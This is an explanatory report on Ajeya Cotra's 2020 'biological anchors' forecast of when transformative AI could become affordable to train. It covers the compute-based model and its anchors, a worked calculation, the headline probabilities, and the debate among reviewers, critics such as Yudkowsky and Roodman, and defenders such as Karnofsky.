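# The influence of the 2020 biological anchors report on AI risk strategy and forecasting

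## What the 2020 report estimated and how its model works

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, shared a long draft titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), also known as Bio Anchors and called the 2020 report here. It estimates when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra gave her estimate as a timeline, which in this field means a probability distribution over the year of arrival. The median was around 2050.

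Developers train modern AI models by running them on an enormous number of examples and adjusting them after each batch. The arithmetic operations this takes, called FLOP, can be counted. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model, using the human brain and its evolution as reference points, and then projected when somebody could afford that many.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander guessed that Cotra's draft would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he called it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but added that its headline date no longer seemed plausible. This section covers what Cotra claimed in the draft, before the report turns to whether it influenced funding or decisions.

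### Forecasting before 2020

Forecasts based on comparisons with the brain long predate the 2020 report. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra traced the tradition to Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s. The roboticist Hans Moravec belongs to the same group. These forecasters estimated how fast the brain computes, projected how the price of computation would fall, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when hardware matching the brain's speed cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra said their predicted dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030.

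She thought that was too early, because a computer fast enough to run a brain is no use without the program, and finding the program takes far more computation than running it. Her main addition to the older method is an estimate of how much computation the search takes.

Other common forecasts came from surveys of AI researchers and from extrapolating how impressive AI systems had become. Cotra had little faith in the extrapolations because nobody agrees on what to measure. She told Filan that one person would say AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and human-level AI was a thousand years away, while another would say that vision, hearing, motor control and language had all been solved and only needed to be combined. She said opinion had split between people who expected human-level AI any day and people who expected it in about 70 years. She wanted a single broad probability distribution instead.

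### The question and its four inputs

The 2020 report estimates the year in which some developer could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative if people ran copies of it everywhere. Cotra counted a model as transformative if it would speed up economic growth tenfold, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She used the year of affordability as a proxy for the year transformative AI arrives, but gave reasons why the real date could be earlier or later. It could be earlier because several specialised models together might do the job, and later because the training data and simulated environments might still be missing when the computation became affordable.

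Four quantities go into the model. The first, and much the hardest to estimate, is the compute requirement: the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The other three are trends, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, set them out in a 2022 summary:

- Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement over time. Cotra had it halve every two to three years, up to a limit. She leaned on a study that found a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2018, though she assumed a slower pace than that record implies.
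- The price of compute halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a fall of six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).
- Willingness to spend climbs quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until the largest training run costs 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra took that ceiling from earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

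For each year, the model multiplies the amount a developer would spend by the FLOP a dollar buys. It then calculates how much of the probability distribution over required FLOP, shifted down for algorithmic progress, lies below that product. This share is the probability that transformative AI has become affordable by that year.

### The six anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate the compute requirement. Cotra used six because there is no single right way to count the computation that went into "training" a human brain. The count could cover one childhood or the whole of animal evolution.

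All six depend on an estimate of the brain's computing speed, which Cotra took from a separate report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The central estimate is about 1e15 FLOP per second (1e15 is a one followed by 15 zeros). It is based on the brain having some 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, which fire roughly once a second, with each firing counted as one to ten operations. In the interview, Cotra called the speed estimate the most important number in the model. It is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and the question of how a machine would compare with a brain adds further uncertainty.

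To compare artificial models with the brain, she looked at how other technologies compare with their natural counterparts. Cameras are bulkier and costlier than eyes for the same acuity, and solar panels convert light into energy better than leaves but cost far more to make. Human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than natural ones. But a transformative model would not need every ability a person has, which might reduce the computation required by one order of magnitude. On balance, she assumed the model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 1e16 FLOP per second of thought.

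| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples lasting seconds to minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples lasting hours to days | 3e34 | 30% |
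| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples lasting months to years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement above the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The medians and weights are Cotra's own. Epoch AI's summary lists different figures for a few of them, such as weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon. It gives only a general range of two to three years for the halving times, with a limit on total progress that depends on the anchor.

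The lifetime and evolution anchors do not require a model of training. For the lifetime anchor, 1e15 FLOP per second over a billion seconds comes to 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than a child does. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that roughly 1e21 creatures about as simple as a nematode worm were alive at any moment, each computing 10,000 FLOP per second, over 1e16 seconds, for a total of 1e41 FLOP.

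She then adjusted for the fact that nobody had built transformative AI by 2020. The largest training run of 2019, for the AI company DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used around 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that much computation had been enough, she argued, some company would have already built transformative AI. So she set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to almost zero and applied a penalty to larger requirements that faded out by 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28, but barely changed the anchors with higher compute requirements.

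Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She told Filan that they were the most subjective part of the exercise and that nearly all the criticism she had received by then concerned them. Many objections from reviewers, and replies from her defenders, came later. As a check, she tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then using only the three neural network anchors, also weighted equally. In both cases the median and the probability of transformative AI within 30 years stayed about the same, but weighting all six equally changed the probabilities for the next five and ten years a good deal.

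### Horizon length

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them, and they differ in one input. Cotra's formula for them is:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process what a person would process in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The term in brackets is the number of training examples the model needs, which Cotra estimated from existing models. H is the horizon length.

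Horizon length is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. One such stretch counts as one example. A language model guesses the next word and learns at once whether it was right, so its horizon is about a second. A StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes to find out if it won, and a student may work for an hour on a problem before checking the back of the book. At the far end, an animal lives for years before its success at reproducing gives natural selection anything to work on. (METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now publishes a "time horizon" that is a different quantity: the length of task a model can complete.)

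Since H multiplies everything else, a thousandfold longer horizon requires about a thousand times more compute. Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, 3 billion parameters, and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Her scaling rule (K of 1,700 and α of 0.8) requires roughly 65 billion one-hour examples. The total is about 2e25 FLOP, which at 1e17 FLOP per dollar would have cost $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

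Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon length H needed to train a transformative model, and she found everything from one second to several years plausible. Her case for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently the standard training algorithm learns. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it could not do most language-based jobs. A transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn, as evolution did with animals. Evolution selected over whole generations, so the natural first guess for H is months or years.

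Several things could shorten the horizon needed in training. A human supervisor can reward a good next step without waiting for the final outcome, much as parents praise tooth-brushing long before its benefits appear. Long reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn separately and then chain. Short-range skill may also carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes in games that last about 20 minutes.

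Most real tasks mix short and long skills, and Cotra showed that the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In her example, a fixed fraction of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on from one second up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. She had no evidence to settle the fraction, so she divided the range of horizons into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year, and gave the middle part the most weight.

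### The medium-horizon anchor, worked through

The medium-horizon anchor starts at 3e34 FLOP in 2020. This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress halves this requirement every two years. It also assumes that a dollar buys 1e17 FLOP in 2020, a figure Cotra called optimistic for that year, and twice as much every two and a half years. Spending starts at an assumed round figure of $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the US economy, about $200 billion at its 2020 size.

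| Year | Compute requirement (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | Affordable compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5e33 | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 |
| 2030 | 9e32 | 1.6e18 | $6 billion | 9e27 |
| 2035 | 1.7e32 | 6.4e18 | $32 billion | 2e29 |
| 2040 | 3e31 | 2.6e19 | $180 billion | 5e30 |
| 2043 | 1.0e31 | 5.9e19 | $200 billion | 1.2e31 |

In 2025 the requirement is more than ten million times the computation anyone could buy. By 2035 it is about 800 times as much, and late in 2042 the two are equal. Because the requirement of 3e34 is a median, this anchor taken alone gives a 50% chance that enough computation can be bought by then.

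Some of these choices have a fairly small effect on the date. A starting budget of $100 million instead of $1 billion delays the crossing only to 2044, and letting the spending ceiling grow with the economy brings it forward by less than a year. The floor on algorithmic progress matters more. By 2042 the requirement has halved eleven times, a reduction of about 2,000-fold. If progress stopped at 1,000-fold, the crossing would move to 2046.

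Horizon length, or how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback, affects the forecast most. With every other assumption unchanged, the lines cross around 2034 using the short-horizon median of 1e31, and around 2056 using the long-horizon median of 1e38, or later if a floor intervenes. This gap of more than 20 years agrees with Cotra's remark that intuitions about horizon length drove much of the disagreement she met.

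### The headline probabilities

Combining the weighted anchors gives the curve that people quote, which shows the probability of transformative AI arriving by a given year. Epoch AI lists its main points as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with 10% reached in 2031 and 50% in 2052. The curve cannot rise above 90% because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the compute requirement exceeded the evolution anchor.

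Later accounts give different numbers for the same model. Alexander's 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 explainer for general readers by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the overall estimate as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

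These figures fit one curve. Alexander gives the years in which the curve passes 10% and 50%, while Karnofsky picks the years and rounds the probability at each. A curve at 10% in 2031 and 15% in 2036 is above 10% in 2036, and one that reaches 50% in 2052 is still near 50% in 2055. According to Epoch AI, Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid signaling too much precision.

The year 2036 comes from an earlier claim. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra told Filan that testing this claim was loosely a focus of the project, because a credible case for arrival within 10 to 20 years would affect how much the foundation spent on AI risk and how specific its bets could be. Public discussion focuses mostly on the median, but the early part of the curve mattered more to the foundation.

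### A draft, with warnings attached

Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. After an internal review, she posted the result on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. In her post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she linked to a shared folder and asked for feedback. She wrote that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework, that the numbers were "very much in flux", and that there might well be errors. She also asked people not to spread the report in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

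The draft's cover notice repeats the request and the disclaimer, and says the foundation had not officially published the draft for these reasons. Cotra also thanked two of the foundation's technical advisors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic), and warned readers not to attribute the conclusions to them. The draft was unusually complete for an unofficial document. It came with Python code, a template spreadsheet, and conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast alongside her best guess, so readers who disagreed with an input could change it and see how the date moved. The research organisation Ought connected the model to its forecasting tool so that people could compare their inputs.

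Cotra thought the model gave too much probability to transformative AI arriving in the next few years, because obstacles it left out, such as regulation, could cause delays even when the compute was affordable. She thought it gave too little probability over many decades, because researchers would probably find routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Karnofsky reports her view that the forecast is likely to be too aggressive in the near term, too conservative beyond 50 years, and most useful in between.

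In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that she trusted the model's median most, but that Open Philanthropy was more interested in the early tail. Her choice of weights affected the early tail most, and the result there also depended on how far she discounted the low-compute anchors because no company had yet built transformative AI. She expected her personal distribution to be somewhat wider than the model's, whose estimates of the 2020 compute requirement already spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She told Filan that people should have been very uncertain about the date before her report and should still be very uncertain after it.

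## What reviewers and critics said, and what defenders answered

Cotra had asked for feedback on her draft. Open Philanthropy commissioned written reviews from outside experts and put them in a public folder. Forecasters, bloggers and AI safety researchers also argued about the draft in their own posts, mostly in 2021 and 2022. A few people wrote both a commissioned review and a post.

### The review folder

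Karnofsky explained in the 2021 post *AI Timelines* why Open Philanthropy wanted reviewers. Some years earlier, he and his colleagues had begun to suspect that AI could make this the most important century in history, and they wanted to find any fatal flaw in the idea before acting on it. They talked to AI researchers and economists but could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to criticise it. So they turned the main arguments into technical reports, including Cotra's, and then commissioned people to find flaws in them.

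Machine learning researchers reviewed the 2020 report. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) lists one anonymous reviewer and six named ones, with their positions as of June 2022. Roger Grosse taught computer science at the University of Toronto, and Julian Michael was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Sam Bowman was a visiting researcher at Anthropic, and Rohin Shah worked on DeepMind's safety team. Jennifer Lin was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival. Marius Hobbhahn had a grant for independent research on AI safety.

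Four of those six worked on AI safety or at organisations close to it, and the funder had picked the reviewers. The folder is good evidence that technically able people read the report closely, but weaker evidence of what machine learning researchers in general thought of it. Open Philanthropy sent a companion report on explosive economic growth to academic economists, and some of them were much harsher. Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". A forum critic who went through all the folders in 2022 found the reviews of Cotra's draft mostly milder than the others.

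Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviews contained "significant points of disagreement", but saw no case where a report contradicted a clear consensus among experts or in the literature. He also wrote that no field of experts on the question existed, so such a contradiction was unlikely. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but answered that waiting for a mature field would waste years that might matter, and that more publicity would attract better critics.

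The reviews the foundation had received by then did not change the headline forecast. In the same post, Karnofsky still attributed to the 2020 report the probabilities he had listed in his explainer, including about 50% by 2055. Some reviews, such as Lin's, came later. At the end of 2021 the report was still a set of Google documents.

### Roodman on averaging rival hypotheses

David Roodman, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, while Cotra was still writing it. The foundation added his review to the public folder much later. He objected mainly to what he called the draft's "ecumenical approach", in which Cotra averaged estimates of the compute requirement that contradicted one another.

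Roodman thought this threw information away. The frameworks all estimate the same quantity, the FLOP it takes to train transformative AI, so in principle they should agree. Bayesian statistics combines several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their probability distributions and rescaling the product to add up to one.

For example, the short-horizon anchor might be a bell curve centred on 1e31 FLOP and the long-horizon anchor a bell curve centred on 1e38, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Averaging them gives two peaks and a 25% chance that 1e31 FLOP or less is enough. Multiplying them gives a single peak at about 3e34, where neither anchor put much probability, and cuts that chance to about one in 2,000. Roodman admitted that a peak there looks weird. The intuition is that if both measurements are to be believed, the middle value is the least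 unlikely one.

He wanted Cotra to ask what the least implausible way of reconciling the frameworks would be, and whether the answer pointed to a single one, rather than apply the formula mechanically. His own candidate has two levels of training. At the lower level, a single neural network learns, as an animal does while it grows up. At the upper level, AI researchers search for a good design, as evolution does in nature. Each step of the design search requires one whole training run. If one run took as much computation as a human lifetime of thought, about 1e24 FLOP, and researchers needed a million attempts, the total would be 1e30 FLOP. The lifetime and evolution anchors then become two parts of one calculation, and the open question is how many attempts human researchers need.

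Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the charitable movement that Open Philanthropy is close to, mostly sided with Cotra. One argued that her anchors are rival descriptions of the first transformative system. Since a system trained on short tasks and one trained on year-long tasks cannot both come first, the commenter said, it makes no sense to multiply the two distributions, and the natural procedure is to weight each by the probability that its anchor is right and add them. Multiplication would be right if the anchors were separate pieces of evidence about one fixed number.

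This defence works for the three neural network anchors, which describe different ways of training a model, but less well for the lifetime and evolution anchors. Nobody expects a developer to rerun the evolution of animals, and Cotra used the evolution anchor's compute total as something like an upper bound. Another commenter pointed out that if any one of several routes would be enough, the arrival date should be the earliest of their dates, not an average or a product.

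The method used to combine forecasts matters most for the early years, which were the ones Open Philanthropy cared about. Grilo and Holm fitted curves to three forecasts (Cotra's, a survey of AI researchers and an estimate from base rates) and combined them in two ways. A weighted average gave a 19% chance of transformative AI by 2036, while Roodman's rule gave 8%. For 2100 the two methods gave similar results, 74% and 77%. Cotra kept the averaging in the draft she posted that September.

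### Long tasks and unknown architectures

Much of the remaining disagreement among technical readers was about what kind of task a transformative model has to learn. Cotra wrote that some of the foundation's technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute. Karnofsky also knew AI researchers who thought the giant training runs in the report were unnecessary, because a model that had learned many short tasks would already be close to transformative.

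People on the other side expected models to learn short tasks soon but long-range planning much later, because a model that learned as inefficiently as those of 2020 would have to practise the long tasks themselves. One commenter pointed out that both camps predicted rapid progress on short language tasks over the next few years, so that progress would not show which camp was right. Only performance on long tasks could do that, and in 2020 there was almost none to measure.

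Jennifer Lin's April 2022 review, which later won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, raised a different worry. She gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence. If they do not, developers have to search for one that does, and nobody knows how to describe a space of designs that is small enough to search and certain to contain a good one. This worry applies particularly to the evolution anchor, which Cotra used as a fallback on the grounds that a developer can, if all else fails, use as much computation as evolution did. A developer searching the wrong space could use that much computation without finding a design that works.

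Cotra had allowed for this by giving 10% weight to requirements above the evolution anchor. A commenter who favoured early dates put Lin's intuition at roughly 50% and Cotra's at 10%, and said he considered even 5% generous. He conceded that he did not know how to argue anyone from one number to another.

Other readers had a more practical reason to doubt that the evolution anchor was a ceiling. Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but left out the computation needed to simulate their environment. She thought the brains would probably account for most of the total. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviewed the criticisms, discussed how far each should move Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP, and gave an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

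### The public critics

Aldred (2022), in *AI timelines by bio anchors*, collected the public debate. Apart from some forecasting projects, nearly every entry comes from people who post on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or blogs with the same readers. The list is evidence that this community treated the 2020 report as the main position to argue with, but not that anyone else paid attention to it. The critics also shared many of Cotra's assumptions, including that transformative AI this century was a serious possibility.

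Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that the report's compute requirement was too high. He described his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* as the closest thing to a public rebuttal he had written. In it, he considered what AI researchers could build with 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computation than they had, or a trillion times as much. He thought they could very probably build something transformative.

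The largest training run of 2019 used 1e23 FLOP, and a trillion times that is 1e35. In Cotra's table, the anchors with medians below 1e35 have 65% of the weight. The long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the "none of these" category share the other 35%, and Kokotajlo's view amounts to saying that this is far too much. The natural reply, found in Lin's review, is that computation on that scale is useful only to someone who knows what to train with it. Karnofsky cited Kokotajlo's essay in support of the 2020 report, as an illustration of how much spare computation developers would have by 2060. He took this as a reason to trust the later part of Cotra's curve.

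**Brains and machines use computation differently.** LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* in December 2021. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) The essay is a long fictional dialogue in which he argues with his younger self, past forecasters and a character named OpenPhil.

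Yudkowsky began with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for 2010 by extrapolating computer speed up to the speed of a brain. As Scott Alexander recounts on Astral Codex Ten, Moravec's hardware forecast was almost exactly right, with computers reaching his target in 2008, and his estimate of the brain's speed was only about a hundred times below Cotra's. But no human-level AI appeared. Cotra's explanation is that Moravec forgot to count the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with the brain itself. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he argued, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in unrelated ways. He thought they use computation in equally unrelated ways, and that people find the comparison plausible only because they know so little about how either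 one does. He also thought the computation evolution used was irrelevant, because evolution and engineers design things so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs.

Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if four conditions held. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at around the power use of an insect, and begin to see and recognise speech just as its power use approached the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available. He thought computation met these conditions and power did not. His case for comparing computation in brains and machines therefore rests on an observed pattern and does not require them to work alike.

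Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, made the historical argument in the most upvoted comment on the essay. He wrote that computation devoted to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour had grown by only a few, and that attempts to separate their effects attributed more of the progress to hardware. He thought a forecast based on inputs should include labour and time too, but give computation the most weight.

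Another reader thought Karnofsky had missed the point. The reader wrote that evolution and human research take separate paths through the space of possible minds, and that someone has to show that the length of one path is evidence about the length of the other. Karnofsky replied that he needed only a one-sided claim, that human researchers probably need no more computation than evolution used to produce intelligence. He called this a reasonable intuition and did not claim to have proved it.

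Yudkowsky argued that new methods arrive in jumps, whereas Cotra assumed steady algorithmic progress that halves the computation required every two to three years. If that rate had held in the past, a researcher limited to methods from 2017 and earlier could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. A researcher limited to techniques from 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. Yudkowsky found both ideas absurd. He argued that whoever builds AGI will use a method nobody has thought of yet, not a more efficient version of today's.

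Mark Xu offered a model that accounts for these cases. Every algorithm has a range within which more computation improves it, and beyond that range the returns fall off steeply. Within an old algorithm's range, the newest one is only somewhat better. Its larger advantage is that it keeps improving with more computation beyond that range. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, said that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner, Fritz, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the same win by far more than 1,000 times. But he added that software looks much more important if the target is the 2015 level of play, because no amount of hardware makes the old programs that good.

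The chess figures only partly support Cotra's forecast. They explain why computation has tracked progress so well in hindsight, since somebody kept finding the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it existed. Her forecast depends on this continuing up to the level of a human brain. Vanessa Kosoy, who had first objected that early chatbots would not match GPT-3 at any scale, thought Xu's model could justify reading the anchors as upper bounds. If biology uses the best possible algorithm, researchers will match it when they reach the same computation, and if biology uses a worse one, they will match it sooner. She also found it suspicious that one smooth relation should hold across such different algorithms.

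Yudkowsky went further and expected Cotra's date to be too late. Although a new method could in principle need more computation than today's, and Moravec's forecast had been too early, he thought the computation training really required lay somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of all of evolution, and that better methods would bring it closer to the childhood figure. Karnofsky agreed that dramatically new approaches were possible. But neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the history of AI research, and deep learning had produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, so he saw little reason to be confident that something else would replace them by 2040.

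The writer Charles Platt reportedly observed that every forecast puts strong AI about thirty years away. Yudkowsky pointed out that the report, written in 2020 with a median around 2050, fits this pattern exactly. He suggested that a model with so many adjustable parts will drift towards whatever answer feels respectable.

Past forecasts only loosely fit Platt's law, which holds that AI forecasts always put strong AI about 30 years away. Moravec's forecast was 22 years ahead, as was Ray Kurzweil's from 2001. Matthew Barnett fitted a straight line to a larger set of predictions gathered by the research group AI Impacts. The line implied that a forecaster in 2020 would pick a date more than 30 years away. When he dropped all predictions later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit to Platt's law improved and the median prediction was 25 years ahead. Astral Codex Ten remained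 undecided and noted that Cotra's forecast was 32 years ahead.

**The result depends on Moore's law.** Alexander also found it odd that four of Cotra's six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050, even though her estimates of the computation required differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude. This could look like independent methods converging on the truth, or like someone steering them toward those dates.

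Cotra assumed that spending, chip prices and algorithms would all improve exponentially. At the rates she chose, needing ten times as much computation delays developers by only about two and a half years while budgets are growing, and by under four years once budgets reach their ceiling. Enormous differences between anchors therefore produce only modest differences between dates, and the forecast depends heavily on the assumed trends. The anonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained in *On bio anchors* (2022) that it depended mainly on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation.

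How accurate this is depends on the period. In 2020 the medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 FLOP was about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs. In the forecast, this gap closes by late 2042, with growing budgets accounting for 5.3 of those orders, better algorithms for 3.4 and cheaper chips for only 2.7. But budgets stop growing quickly around 2040, and after that the forecast depends mostly on cheaper chips and better algorithms. If chip prices stayed at their 2020 level, the gap would close in 2061 instead of 2042, and only if algorithms improved without limit. If algorithmic gains also stopped at a factor of 1,000, a budget of $200 billion would never buy enough compute.

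Alexander tested milder changes to Cotra's assumptions on Astral Codex Ten, using her spreadsheet. He slowed the price halving from 2.5 years to 3.5, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. He also assumed that algorithms would improve faster, which moved the estimate earlier. The median went from 2052 to about 2065, which he considered a small change. The larger error in Cotra's trends turned out to be in the opposite direction. According to a later comparison that Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026, she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

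Hobbhahn, who had also reviewed the draft, objected that Cotra used single values for inputs that nobody knew precisely. She gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used one best guess for each trend. In the medium-horizon case, if the requirement halves every 16 months (the rate researchers had measured for image recognition), the date is 2038. If it halves every three years and chip prices halve every three and a half, the date is 2053. Both dates ignore any limit on algorithmic gains. A model that included this spread would have much the same median but fatter tails on both sides.

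Cotra accounted for uncertainty about the trends through the aggressive and conservative versions of her forecast, whose medians Grilo and Holm give as 2040 and 2090. She thought that anything from about a 2% to a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036 could be defensible. But people quoted her best-guess curve, which treats the trends as certain.

### The soft upper bound

Karnofsky's main defence of the 2020 report was that its critics had misunderstood its purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses he had heard people describe. He thought it unlikely that anyone would produce transformative AI the way the model assumes, by blind trial and error on enormously long tasks. He expected narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and broaden over time, without any single decisive training run. He also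 agreed that computation was probably not the only obstacle. A climate model, he wrote, tries to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess, whereas Cotra's model leaves out influences that he considered almost certain to matter.

Karnofsky kept the argument that, if the trends hold, developers will be able to afford training runs by about 2060 for models ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. They will also have had 40 years to improve algorithms, gather data and build companies around AI. He said he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought the person making so large a claim carried some burden of proof.

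One commentator said that by 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed, and that he would be significantly surprised if that were not enough for transformative AI. He found the case for 2036 plausible but thought it needed several uncertain things to go right. He also said how far other people's estimates could differ from his before he stopped understanding their reasons.

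| Transformative AI by | Cotra's curve | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 15–18% | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | over 50% | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 80% | about 67% | 33–90% |

Cotra's text gives a good deal of support to reading her median as a bound. She wrote that she was estimating when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and that by then somebody might well have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. On that reasoning, the true probability should be at least as high as her curve at every date. But she also listed things that pull the other way, such as missing training data, and concluded that the curve was most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate". Karnofsky quoted this passage in his reply to Yudkowsky. The reply does correct Yudkowsky on one point, since Cotra did discuss the possibility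 of a completely different method, but it does not show that she offered her median as a bound.

Karnofsky's probabilities for 2060 and 2100 are below Cotra's, so he did not treat the curve as a lower bound on his own either. That is consistent if the burden of proof and the obstacles the model omits outweigh the cheaper routes. But in that case the model bounds very little by itself, and his forecast depends mostly on the informal judgement he adds to it. He said he knew several people who had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same analysis.

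Yudkowsky also disputed the bound, arguing that an estimate of the compute a method needs limits the date only if the method works. He suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky replied that something not too far from that architecture was a strong contender. Both considered the assumption that it would work tentative, but Karnofsky thought it was probably true and Yudkowsky thought it was probably false. This was their main disagreement, and Lin had already raised the same doubt as a reason AI could take much longer.

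Most readers kept using the median. Alexander compared Cotra's date with those from the forecasting site Metaculus and a survey of AI researchers, treating all three as estimates of the same year. Grilo and Holm compared medians. Karnofsky's summary table for general readers listed the 2020 report under "Probability estimates for transformative AI" and gave its 50% year without mentioning a bound. Years later, Yudkowsky accused the foundation of having promoted long timelines to the detriment of its funding. A respondent in the thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who had known the foundation's thinking more closely than the public did, disputed that it had promoted anything but agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair description of its beliefs around 2020.

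The difference matters for planning, because someone who reads 2052 as a soft upper bound should prepare for an earlier date, while someone who reads it as a median puts half the probability after 2052.

Karnofsky also defended forecasts of "a few decades" in general. He pointed out that his own median was then about 40 years, so the method did not lead everyone to the thirty years of Platt's law. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he gave as 2010 to 2020, looked impressive. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, he argued, Moravec was off by 40 or 50 years but still much closer than the many people who dismissed the idea. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec did better still.

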